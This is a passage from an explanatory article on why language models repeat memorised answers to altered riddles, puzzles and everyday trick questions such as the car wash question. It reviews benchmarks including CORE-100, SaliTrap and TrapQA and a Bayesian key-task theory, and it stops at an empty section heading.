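At least one answer key may still have been too strict. In that riddle, two fathers and two sons catch four fish, and one father says that this is enough for everyone to have one each. The key's answer is four people, but the question also allows three (a grandfather, a father and a son), with one fish left over. One disputed riddle can't change the overall result much, because each of the 30 altered riddles contributes at most about 3 percentage points to the average, and the gap is 34 points.

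### Altered logic puzzles

A larger collection of altered puzzles gives similar results for older models, including some that reason before answering. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 well-known logic puzzles, changing constraints, numbers or other details so that the stock solution no longer worked. They call it "phantom recall" when a model confidently gives a remembered solution or line of reasoning that does not fit the new puzzle.

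The study tested eleven models. The strongest solved nearly all the original puzzles but far fewer of the variants. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved the most variants, 59.7%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 58.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 54.4% and GPT-4o only 29.5%. Three people graded the commercial models' answers. Among the five open models, accuracy on the variants ranged from 22.1% for Mistral 7B to 49.7% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

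Comparing o3 with GPT-4o puzzle by puzzle suggests that written-out reasoning helps. There were 48 variants that only o3 solved and three that only GPT-4o solved. Both models failed on 57, so a large share of the errors remained even with reasoning. The comparison isn't a clean test of reasoning, though, because the two models differ in other ways.

Some of the variants are also strange. In a familiar puzzle, a dog crosses a river without using a bridge or getting wet, because the river is frozen. In one variant, the day is hot and rainy, and the dog crosses without getting "a single fur wet". The intended answer is evidently that the dog is bald. But the text also says that a bridge is the only way across and that the dog didn't use one. A model may fail here because it repeats the frozen-river solution, but it may also fail simply because the puzzle contradicts itself.

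The researchers tried to remove ambiguity. They rewrote a puzzle when a model gave an unintended but valid answer, and turned 43 open-ended variants into questions with a limited choice of answers. For the river puzzle, the new question asks whether it is more likely that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald. This makes the intended answer clearer but doesn't remove the contradiction.

### A Monty Hall problem in which switching is wrong

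Probability puzzles avoid this kind of dispute, because anyone can calculate the answer. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant chooses one of three doors, which hide a car and two goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show a goat, then offers to let the contestant switch. Switching wins the car two times out of three, which surprises most people, and the advice to switch has become famous.

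*How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) includes a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the contestant should not switch doors. Two doors hide sheep and one hides a car. One sheep belongs to a billionaire who will pay a great deal to get it back, so the contestant wants this "golden" sheep instead of the car. The contestant can recognise it, but the host can't tell the sheep apart. After the contestant chooses a door, the host randomly opens one of the other doors that hide a sheep, revealing the ordinary one.

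The answer depends on how likely the host was to reveal an ordinary sheep in each case.

| Contestant's door hides | Chance | Chance that the host then reveals the ordinary sheep | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden sheep | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Ordinary sheep | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

If the contestant had chosen the ordinary sheep, the only sheep left for the host to reveal would have been the golden one. If the contestant had chosen the car, the host would have picked between the two sheep at random. Overall, the host reveals the ordinary sheep with probability 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2. The chance that the contestant already has the golden sheep is therefore 1/3 divided by 1/2, or 2/3, so staying wins twice as often as switching.

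Several models still recommended switching. Avena and colleagues do not say how many, so this is evidence that the error occurs but not of how common it is. The wrong answer matches the famous solution to the original problem, which makes recall a likely cause. But a model could also recommend switching after getting the calculation wrong, since the question offers just three answers: switch, don't switch, or it makes no difference.

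The rest of the study gives some idea of how much recognition helps. The researchers tested eight pairs of model configurations, with and without written-out reasoning, and ran every problem four times. The models were almost perfect on classic paradoxes in their usual wording, apart from Simpson's paradox. On versions with a different story, accuracy fell by more than 20% on average. Some of the stronger models still recognised the original problem, so the fall may understate how much they depended on familiar wording.

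The study's largest contrast is harder to interpret because it compares different problems from different sources. The models averaged 96% on 50 textbook exercises and 59% on 20 counterintuitive problems, with GPT-5.4 reaching 84% on the counterintuitive set when it reasoned first. The gap between the two sets may reflect difficulty as well as the counterintuitive problems' misleading resemblance to familiar ones.

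### Did larger models do worse?

The results vary across tests. On the sibling problems, larger models generally did better, both overall and within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Most of the small models scored close to zero.

On the altered riddles, some bigger or newer models did worse than smaller or older ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company, even though it was much better at the genuine riddles. GPT-5.4 scored slightly below GPT-4.1. But Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 39 points above Gemini 2.5 Pro, so greater capability doesn't necessarily make a model more likely to get these questions wrong.

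The results may differ because the sibling problem at first had no stored answer to repeat, so being more capable could only help a model. On a famous riddle, a more capable model may be better at following the edited text, but it may also remember the original better. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how the model was trained. Since companies rarely publish the sizes of their commercial models, comparisons between them can't separate the effect of size from that of training.

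### Are these tests fair?

Added difficulty probably doesn't explain the errors on altered problems. The control questions largely rule it out for the sibling problem, and the human results are some evidence against it for the riddles, since people found the altered versions easier. People still missed about one in five of the altered riddles, so a perfect score would be an unreasonable standard for a model.

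The human comparison is also limited, because the participants were mostly new to the riddles, whereas the models had probably seen many of them in training. Each participant answered three genuine and three altered riddles, and Fascendini and colleagues excluded eight answers because the person already knew the riddle. Someone who knew the cowboy riddle might also blurt out that the horse was called Sunday. The results show that the altered questions are easy for people who don't know the originals, but not that people who do know them would resist the familiar answer.

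Participants also saw both kinds of question in one sitting, which may have warned them that some had no trick, while the models saw each question alone. A fairer comparison would teach people the original riddles first and then test them on single altered versions mixed with unrelated questions.

Another objection is that an altered problem can look like a typing error. If a user asks how a cowboy could arrive on Sunday, stay one night and leave on Monday, a reader might suspect that the user meant the famous riddle. Answering the riddle could be reasonable, especially since "How is this possible?" makes little sense when nothing unusual has happened. The best reply would probably point out the difference and answer the question as written, but the riddle test discouraged such replies by requiring one definitive answer.

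This objection is weaker when the prompt spends several sentences explaining the change, as in the story about a billionaire's lost sheep, because the change is then clearly deliberate. It is weakest when the prompt openly redefines a constant or a unit. For example, if a prompt says that an hour has 100 minutes for the purposes of this question and asks how many minutes there are in two hours, the answer is 200. A model that answers 120 has used the memorised value despite a direct instruction. Models do make errors of this kind, so suspected typos can't be the whole explanation.

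All of these tests were also designed to find failures, so their error rates don't apply to ordinary use. *League of LLMs* (2025) offers a rough comparison because its questions weren't designed as traps. In that study, 22 of 280 responses, or about 8%, contained template-matching errors, in which a model follows the pattern of a similar problem instead of solving the one it was given. The rate for current models could be quite different, and none of the altered-puzzle tests described here includes a model released after mid-2026.

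## Why do models miss an obvious constraint in an everyday question?

An altered riddle includes the words that change its answer, but everyday questions often leave out the deciding fact because the person asking assumes everyone knows it. A hidden constraint is an unstated fact of this kind that rules out the answer suggested by a noticeable detail, or cue. In the car wash question, the cue is the short distance, and the hidden constraint is that the car has to get there too.

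### The car wash question

In February 2026, a Mastodon user called Kévin told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. All four recommended walking (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *The Model Says Walk*). The post then drew 943 comments on the forum Hacker News, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026). Some raised the frame problem, an old puzzle in AI research about how a system can tell which unstated facts matter.

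Four days after the post, Wunderlich published a larger test, *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, for Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one service. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single try, 11 chose driving and 42 chose walking, usually on the grounds that 50 metres is a short distance and walking saves fuel. Over ten more tries, only five models were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. Another 15 were right some of the time, and 33 were never right.

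Ten tries are too few to separate these groups well. A model that is right 90% of the time would still get all ten right only about 35% of the time, and one that is right 20% of the time would miss all ten about 11% of the time. The data therefore don't support Wunderlich's conclusion that the correct answer "isn't accessible" to the 33 models that always failed. The post also recommends Opper's own product for this kind of error, so the company has a commercial interest in the problem.

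The models' reasons are more informative than their scores. On the single try, Perplexity's Sonar chose driving, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them causes pollution. It made the same argument in the ten later tries but chose walking every time. In one reply, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the relevant fact, that the user might need to drive the car into an automatic wash, but still recommended walking.

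Rapidata, a company that collects human judgments, asked 10,000 people the same forced-choice question, and 71.5% correctly said drive. GPT-5 did about as well, with seven correct answers out of ten. The people had no time to think and nothing at stake, so the 28.5% who said walk probably include some careless clicks. Still, the result undermines the claim that any human gets this right instinctively.

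### Is the question ambiguous?

Some people blame the question, including a social media user quoted in IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think* who called it a "stupid and unclear example". The car might already be at the car wash, or the user might only want to ask about prices. A model could ask what the user means, but IBM scientist Chris Hay thought clarifying questions would soon annoy people. His colleague Marina Danilevsky saw the puzzle as a test of whether a model can infer the user's intent.

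The usual reply is that people rely on default assumptions in ordinary conversation. *The Car Wash Test*, a blog post, argues that unless the user mentions something unusual, a listener should assume the user is with the car, the car runs, and the goal is to get it washed.

Ambiguity in the question is a weak excuse for the standard reply, which recommends walking because it is efficient and doesn't address where the car is. Claude Opus 4.5 arguably did rely on another reading, since it suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through.

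### Varying the distance

A model may answer "walk" whether or not the constraint affected its choice. To test for an effect, Li and colleagues studied seven open-weight models, whose published parameters let researchers run them and read exact probabilities. After each prompt, they added the word "Final:" and computed the log-odds of "walk" against "drive" as the next word. The result is positive when the model favours "walk" and negative when it favours "drive".

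When the car wash was 100 metres away, six of the seven models gave "walk" a higher probability than "drive" in all six wordings of the question. Their average log-odds ranged from 2.2 to 13.8, which makes "walk" between nine times and about a million times as probable as "drive". They did little better on two similar questions, about filling up at a nearby gas station and replacing a flat tire at a nearby shop. Across all three questions, these six models answered 9 of 108 prompts correctly. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, answered 16 of 18 correctly.

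The researchers then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for both the car wash and a coffee shop. Walking to a coffee shop makes sense when it is near and driving makes sense when it is far, so the log-odds should start high and fall with distance. Distance shouldn't matter for the car wash, because the car has to be there. If the constraint governed the decision, the car wash curve would be roughly flat and below zero throughout.

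None of the seven curves was flat. The log-odds of walking fell with distance for the car wash much as they did for coffee, but started lower. Li and colleagues describe the pattern as s_car(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ, where s is the log-odds of walking, d is the distance and δ is a roughly constant negative number.

| Model | Log-odds for coffee at 10 m | Log-odds for car wash at 10 m | Average shift (δ) | First prefers driving for coffee | First prefers driving for car wash |
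|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −4.9 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | −7.1 | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | −2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 500 m | 10 m |

Qwen3-32B, for example, began to favour driving at 5 kilometres for coffee and at 2 kilometres for the car wash. The constraint clearly had some effect, but the model still favoured walking to a car wash a kilometre away. GPT-OSS-120B got the car wash right, although its shift was almost the same as Qwen3.5-27B's. Its preference for walking was already slight, even for coffee 10 metres away, so a small shift was enough to reverse it.

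The shift is less constant than the formula suggests. For Qwen3-8B, the gap between the two curves is 8.8 at 10 metres but averages 4.9 over all distances. Li and colleagues also report correlations of at least 0.80 between the curves, but any two curves that fall with distance will correlate strongly, even if the gap between them changes. A slope doesn't prove that a model ignored the constraint. Someone who thought there was a small chance that the user only wanted to visit the car wash would also become surer about driving as the distance grew. The coffee prompts also differ from the car wash prompts in more than the constraint, since mentioning a car might itself favour "drive".

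These probabilities may not predict ordinary replies well. GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving in every wording Li and colleagues tested, but chose it only once in ten tries in Wunderlich's test. The two tests used different wordings and distances. Li and colleagues also made the models answer at once, whereas Wunderlich had them give reasons, and a model may reach a different answer if it writes out its reasons first.

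Models sometimes answer correctly despite the cue. In one set of prompts, a cheaper shop could not provide the service the user needed, and five of the six models tested chose the right shop at every price difference. In another, the user had to get a large purchase home, and four of the six never recommended carrying it, whatever the distance. The curves still had shapes similar to those of their controls, but they were shifted far enough to produce the right answer.

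### Which constraints do models miss?

To measure how common the problem is, Li and colleagues wrote a benchmark of 500 everyday prompts and tested 14 models on it, ten times per prompt. In 142 of the prompts, a cue such as a short distance or a low price suggests one answer, but a hidden constraint rules it out. Another model graded the replies, and two human annotators agreed with its grades 89.7% of the time on a sample of 300.

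On those 142 prompts, the models were right 84.2% of the time on average. They were wrong most often when an object had to be at the destination, which the researchers call a presence constraint.

| Type of constraint | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Procedural | The store is closed | 81.7% |
| Scope | A gas station doesn't repair tires | 83.9% |
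| Capability | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
| Validity | The car has a flat tire | 93.3% |

Several capable models scored only about 60% on presence constraints, including GPT-5.4 (60.6%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (60.0%). Llama 4 Scout scored 29.4%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 91.1%.

It is unclear why presence constraints are so much harder. It may be because they concern where the car will be after the trip, while the other constraints concern something the prompt draws attention to, such as the sofa or the tire. The benchmark can't test this, because its presence questions also tend to use short distances as the cue, and distance was the most misleading cue overall.

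The benchmark also includes 141 rewrites in which the constraint no longer applies. In one, the user is going to the car wash to pick up a gift card, so walking is fine. Average accuracy on these was lower, at 73.9%. GPT-OSS-120B had the worst score when the constraint applied, 70.6%, but one of the best when it didn't, 87.2%. Some models that scored better when the constraint applied may therefore simply have preferred the cautious option.

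The rewrites can't settle the question because they often changed much more than the constraint. The grading was also unreliable. In a separate check, a grading model assessed answers to questions with the constraint removed. When it was also given a description of the original constraint, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. Without the description, its grades matched the models' recorded choices every time.

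### Applying a constraint that isn't there

The answer "drive" may come from working out that the car has to be at the car wash, or from a general bias towards driving. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, an older and smaller model than many that failed, got Wunderlich's question right ten times out of ten, but either explanation fits that score. Researchers can tell the two apart by removing the constraint and checking whether the answer changes.

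Li and colleagues built a second benchmark, CORE-100, with 100 scenarios, each in two versions that differ by a very small edit. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" removes the constraint that the object is too heavy to carry, which changes the better action. Five people judged each version. The researchers kept a scenario only if at least four agreed on the better action in each version, and two other people confirmed that nothing else important had changed. In July 2026, the researchers ran ten models seven times each on every prompt, forcing a choice between two actions.

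The measure they use is selectivity. It is the rate at which a model picks the constrained action (the one that the constraint requires, such as driving) when the constraint applies, minus the rate at which it picks the same action when the constraint is gone:

S = p_A − p_R

Selectivity is how often a model picks the constrained action when it is needed, minus how often it picks that action when it isn't. A model that always answers "drive" scores 1 − 1 = 0, one that always answers "walk" scores 0 − 0 = 0, and a perfect score is 1. Claude Opus 4.6 picked the constrained action every time it was needed but also 18% of the time when it wasn't, so its selectivity is 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82. The human raters' selectivity is 0.965 − 0.098 = 0.867.

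| | Constraint applies (p_A) | Constraint removed (p_R) | Selectivity (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Human raters | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

Nine of the ten models were less selective than the raters. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored slightly higher than the raters, but the difference is well within the margin of error. The raters' score is somewhat inflated, because their ratings were also used to choose which scenarios stayed in the benchmark.

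All ten models applied absent constraints more often than they missed real ones, so a test made up only of trap questions overstates their accuracy. If a model misses real constraints at rate u and applies absent ones at rate o, its accuracy is 1 − u on trap questions and 1 − (u + o)/2 over both versions, a gap of (o − u)/2. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% on the trap questions but 91% overall, a gap of (0.18 − 0)/2, or 9 percentage points. GPT-5.4 had the largest gap, at 11 points, and the raters had a gap of about 3 points.

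The difference also affects rankings. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on trap questions but fourth on both versions together, while DeepSeek R1 rose from fifth to second. Claude Opus 4.6 mostly chose the constrained action in both versions of 19 scenarios, and it didn't mostly miss a real constraint in any of the 100.

Selectivity gives the two errors equal weight, which may not suit every use. Walking to the car wash leaves the car unwashed, which is worse than wasting a little fuel by driving to fetch a lamp. For practical advice, a cautious model could therefore be preferable to a more selective one that occasionally misses a real constraint. But a high score on trap questions is poor evidence that a model has recognised the constraint.

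Presence constraints were again the hardest. Across all ten models, the constrained action was chosen when needed 73% of the time for presence constraints and between 92% and 100% of the time for the other types. Asked whether to walk across the street to have new tires put on a car, the models said to drive only 46% of the time on average. The results vary too much between models to support Li and colleagues' general conclusion that frontier models have not solved the car wash problem. On the 16 presence scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 were right 96% of the time, GPT-5.4 47%, and Llama 4 Scout 28%.

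The researchers also tried stating the missing fact, for example by adding that the couch is far too heavy to carry. This raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy on the trap questions from 80% to 97%, and GPT-OSS-120B's from 87% to 98%. An irrelevant clause of the same length, about the colour of the couch's cover, made almost no difference. These models can evidently use the fact once it is in the prompt, so much of their difficulty is in applying it when the prompt leaves it out. Instructions on how to approach the question can also correct the car wash answer. However, in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a structured prompt that always worked alone succeeded at most 30% of the time inside a longer production prompt.

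### Requests that can't work

In the car wash question, one of the two options achieves the user's goal. The task is harder when the whole plan is impossible and the model has to object. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) collected 1,145 such requests in a benchmark called SaliTrap. Examples include carrying water in a slotted spoon, fuelling an electric car at a petrol station, and buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain. The requests contain an average of about six numbers each, such as prices, times and distances, which make them look like ordinary planning problems. A model passes only if it points out the impossibility and doesn't produce a plan that ignores it.

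Wu and colleagues call this failure "salience bias", meaning that prominent details lead the model to start calculating before it has checked whether the task makes sense. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of the 12 models, at 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5%. Eight models scored below 30%. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most selective model on CORE-100, scored only 14.4%, so choosing well between two actions is evidently a different skill from telling users that their plan won't work.

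These percentages don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept requests that at least one strong model had failed and rewrote those that models handled too easily. Claude Opus 4.7 also helped write and grade the candidates, so its first place warrants caution. SaliTrap also has the weakness that Li and colleagues identified. Every request is a trap, so a model that objected even to ordinary requests would still do well.

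Requests with more numbers had lower pass rates within each of the four types of trap. This fits the idea that prominent details cause the failures, but requests with many numbers may also be longer or more complicated in other ways. Adding or removing numbers in the same request would be a better test.

Models often noticed the problem and carried out the task anyway. GLM-5.1 did so on 44.0% of the requests. When it noticed the problem, it complied roughly 60% of the time. Wu and colleagues report 86.2%, but their calculation leaves out the requests where it noticed the problem and correctly objected.

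The researchers argue that models have the relevant knowledge but that the framing of the task suppresses it. To test this, they took cases in which four models had noticed the problem but complied anyway, and asked about the impossible premise on its own. All four models then answered correctly more than 90% of the time. This is limited support for the argument because the models had already mentioned the problem in those cases. The researchers did not run the same check on requests where a model had shown no sign of noticing anything wrong, where a lack of knowledge is most plausible.

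### Later models and leaked answers

The car wash question is now so well known that a model may answer it correctly because the question was in its training data. In the IBM article, Danilevsky claimed that models had learned the example from Reddit. In an undated vote on Opper's website, one model's argument for driving included the claim that top models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 pass the test. Training on the viral post can hardly explain the original results, since Wunderlich published them only four days after the post appeared.

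Some models still get the question wrong despite its fame. *The Carwash Test, Part II* (Horrocks, May 2026) reports 51 further runs in consumer chat apps, with the distance given as 100 feet. All the GPT models failed with their reasoning mode off, and all except GPT-5.4 passed with it on. Claude Opus 4.7 passed when the app let it decide how much to reason, while Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus failed in all three of its modes. Most of these results come from single runs, and four of the GPT models gave the same wrong reply word for word, so their failures may not be independent.

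Written-out reasoning didn't always help. In April, Horrocks recorded a run in which DeepSeek R1 worked out the correct answer, then started treating the question as a riddle and finally answered "walk". In a May run, it treated the question as a riddle again but kept the correct answer.

In another undated set of votes published by Opper, GPT-5.5 chose walking and Claude Opus 4.8 chose driving. There seem to be no published car wash results for models released since then. Future tests would need new scenarios, preferably in pairs. A model that had memorised "drive" would probably give the same answer when the user only wanted a gift card, which would show up as low selectivity.

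### Is "walk" the frequent answer?

Wunderlich says that the failing models have learned the rule "short distance = walk", and Horrocks says that training data overwhelmingly associate a distance like 100 feet with walking. Neither measured this, and nobody appears to have counted how often these models' training text follows a short distance with advice to walk, so the frequency explanation is an inference in this case.

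Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Models recommend walking less often as the distance grows, even in questions where the car has to make the trip. In the 500-prompt benchmark, 19 scenarios came in versions with a strong, medium or weak cue, and average accuracy was 70.0% with the strong cue, 76.1% with the medium one and 84.3% with the weak one. These results show that the cue affects the answer, but not where the model learned to respond to it. Walking short distances is sensible advice, and developers could have reinforced it in post-training by rewarding replies that favour exercise or saving fuel.

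People rarely write down that a car has to be at the car wash, because it is too obvious, so the training text may contain little that would favour "drive". This absence could matter as much as the patterns the text does contain. Nobody has checked this guess against the data either.

On CORE-100, models chose the constrained action in 12% to 39% of trials even after the researchers had removed the constraint. These errors are harder to explain by how common advice to walk is, because that alone should make models seldom recommend driving when nothing requires it. At least one other learned tendency, perhaps a general preference for the safer option, must be pushing models toward the constrained action.

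## Why can a frequent answer win against the evidence in the prompt?

If frequency causes these errors, perhaps the familiar reading of a prompt starts with such a large advantage that the deciding fact, even when plainly stated, reduces that advantage without eliminating it.

### Prior odds and evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. For two possible readings of a prompt:

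odds after reading the wording = prior odds × weight of the wording

The prior odds are how much more common one reading is than the other among prompts of this kind. The weight of the wording is how much more likely the prompt's words are under that reading than the other.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original surgeon riddle is 1,000 times as common as a version in which the surgeon is the father. Someone types the altered version, in wording that is 200 times as probable under the altered reading as under the original. The odds are 1,000 / 200, or 5 to 1, in favour of the original. A model whose probabilities matched these odds would answer "mother" every time under greedy decoding and five times out of six when sampling at T = 1. If clearer wording favoured the altered reading by 2,000 to 1, the odds would be 2 to 1 for "father", and greedy decoding would give the right answer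 every time.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The prior contributes 6.9 in favour of "mother" and the first wording contributes 5.3 in favour of "father", so "mother" leads by 1.6. The clearer wording contributes 7.6, so "father" leads by 0.7. When the two sides are this close, a modest change of wording can reverse the answer, and this may be how some paraphrases cause correctness flips.

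*Logical Activation Functions* (2021), a paper on neural network design, points out that independent pieces of evidence add up in this form. A single artificial neuron also adds a fixed starting value to a weighted sum of its inputs, so networks are well suited to this calculation, but that doesn't prove that a whole language model performs it. Evidence in a prompt is also rarely independent. For example, once we know that the surgeon is the boy's father, being told that the surgeon is male adds no information.

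Following Bayes' rule is not in itself a mistake. If the altered wording favored the altered riddle by only 200 to 1, a careful human reader should also bet on the original, since five out of six such prompts would be careless copies of it. But almost nobody who meant the original would write "the emphatically male surgeon who is also the boy's father", so those words must be enormously strong evidence for the altered version. A model that still answers "mother" has given them too little weight or started from too extreme a prior, and Bayes' rule doesn't explain why.

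### Coin flips as a test

Coin flips are a convenient test of this account because the correct probabilities are easy to calculate. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, gave small open-weight models 50 variants of an unfinished sentence such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". Every model assigned heads a higher probability than tails.

The researchers then gave the models the coin's probability of landing on heads. Models with only pretraining mostly kept giving heads a probability of about 60% to 80% regardless. Models with post-training did somewhat better, mainly when the coin always or never landed on heads.

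Showing the models a series of coin flips worked better than telling them the coin's bias. Three flips noticeably reduced the error, but even a hundred did not eliminate it. The models' predictions changed roughly as Bayes' rule requires, though with extra weight on recent flips. Gupta and colleagues conclude that most of the remaining error came from poor initial predictions rather than poor updating, but they do not claim that the models explicitly apply the rule.

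The deciding fact in an altered problem usually appears only once, which is more like telling the model the coin's bias than showing it a hundred flips. The comparison is loose because a coin flip has no well-known wrong answer.

In a similar experiment, *BayesBench* (2026) showed models 100 coin flips, one per turn. If a model starts with no view about the coin and sees h heads in n flips, its probability for heads on the next flip should be (h + 1) / (n + 2). For example, after three heads in four flips, the probability should be 4/6, or 67%. The models' estimates usually moved in the right direction, but smaller models often stayed too close to 50% and larger ones often became too confident.

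### The latent key-task model

In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) offer a more detailed theory of how a frequent pattern could override the evidence in the prompt. They describe a model's answer as the result of two hidden steps. The model first selects a key, a noticeable pattern in the prompt that hints at what the prompt is about. It then retrieves a task, the relation or procedure it has learned to associate with that key.

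A key and a task together form a path, and the probability of an answer adds up the contributions of all the paths:

P(y | z) = Σ P(k, t | z) × P(y | z; k, t)

Here z is the prompt, y the answer, k a key and t a task. Each path also has a prior, π(k, t) = π(k) × π(t | k), which is how often the key appears in the pretraining text multiplied by how often the task goes with that key. Suppose, with invented numbers, that short distances appear ten times as often as car washes, and that choosing transport by distance goes with short distances three times as often as "bring the car" goes with car washes. The prior odds for the distance path would then be 30 to 1.

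The theory compares a correct path (k*, t*) with a shortcut path (k_s, t_s), which is more frequent in the pretraining text. It makes three assumptions:

- **Keys:** Only the two candidate keys matter, and the rest of the prompt doesn't change which of them is more probable.
- **Tasks:** Once the key is fixed, only the two candidate tasks matter, and again the prompt doesn't change which is more probable.
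- **Answers:** Each path leads almost entirely to its own answer, and the shortcut path is at least as sure of its answer as the correct path is.

From these, Hu and colleagues derive their main theorem, in which ≳ means "at least roughly":

P(y_s | z) / P(y* | z) ≳ [π(k_s, t_s) / π(k*, t*)] × [P(y_s | z; k_s, t_s) / P(y* | z; k*, t*)] ≳ 1

The first bracket is how much more frequent the shortcut path is, and the second is how much more strongly that path predicts its answer. Both are at least 1, so the shortcut answer y_s is at least about as probable as the correct answer y*.

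The researchers draw two failure modes from this. In key-selection bias, the model relies on the wrong key, such as the distance in the car wash question. In task-retrieval bias, it has the right key but retrieves the wrong relation. Their example is a question about whether a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. The answer is Fermi, but a model may say Einstein because texts link him so strongly with special relativity. The two modes are hard to tell apart in practice. Even the researchers' explanation of the Einstein example involves one key outweighing another.

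### Testing the theory on scientists

To test the theory, Hu and colleagues built a benchmark called TrapQA. Its first part contains 2,925 questions about pairs of scientists with very similar Wikipedia profiles. Google's Gemini wrote a description that fits both scientists, followed by one fact that rules out one of them. One question describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture and was a foreign member of the Royal Society but never won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The model has to choose between Einstein and Edward Witten, and the answer is Witten.

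The researchers also tested whether each model could recall the deciding facts. In separate conversations, they asked one yes-or-no question about each scientist, such as whether Einstein received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The models couldn't search the web.

| Model and setting | Wrong choices, all questions | Wrong choices when both checks were right | Share of errors with both checks right |
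|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 37.2% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | 10.6% | 6.0% | 45.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 19.0% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 2.6% | 36.3% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8% | 7.9% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 6.3% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.5% | 2.0% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.2% | 2.6% | 80.4% |

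Error rates ranged from 2.50% to 37.23%, and in a third to four-fifths of the errors, the model had answered both checks correctly. Gemini's low error rates warrant some caution because Gemini helped write the questions.

Lucky guesses make models look more knowledgeable on yes-or-no checks than they are. A model that knew one fact and guessed the other would get both checks right about as often as it got only one right. DeepSeek V3.2 Chat made 600 errors after getting both checks right and 468 after getting exactly one right, so in the worst case guessing could account for roughly 468 of the 600. Guessing could also account for all the errors that DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner and Claude with high thinking made after getting both checks right. For Gemini with low thinking, the counts were 57 and 16, so most of the 57 errors need another explanation.

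Some of the errors may also be unstable answers that would change on another try. A follow-up paper, *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026), sorted errors on scientist questions whose facts the model had already gotten right. It attributed 57% to distraction by the context, 26% to unstable answers and 15% to missing knowledge. These labels are rough, since the set of questions was meant to exclude missing knowledge.

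When Hu and colleagues put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, the models made no errors in six of the eight settings, and the highest error rate was 3.4%. The models could therefore compare the facts when given them. But the profiles removed the need to recall anything, so this result can't show whether a model that erred without them had failed to recall the deciding fact or had recalled it and given it too little weight.

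The models also tended to fail on the same questions. On 51% of the questions, at least one of the eight settings failed, and on ten questions all eight did. If the settings had made their errors independently, at least one would have failed on about 70% of the questions, and it's very unlikely that all eight would have failed on even one. Similar training text could produce this overlap, but so could hard or faulty questions.

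### Testing it on everyday choices

The second part of TrapQA has 500 everyday questions with two options each. The researchers used a large collection of human word associations to find actions that readily come to mind, then had GPT write situations in which such an action would be wrong. In one, a payroll office scans receipts, so a copy would do, but a toll agency needs the original receipt for a refund. When asked what to submit to payroll, a model chose the original.

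Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the wrong answer on 3.6% of these questions, GPT-5.2 on 8.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 16.2% and DeepSeek's chat model on 36.4%. At least one of the four was wrong on 211 of the 500 questions.

These results are weaker evidence than those from the scientist questions. The researchers don't report scores on matching questions with the constraint removed, so a model that always preferred the more cautious action could score well. They also report no human scores, and a few of the expected answers are debatable. In one question, the model has to choose how to tell a projection operator who is running live captions where a spare cable is. The expected answer is to send a chat message rather than walk over, but a message could also distract the operator.

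### Does the theorem explain these errors?

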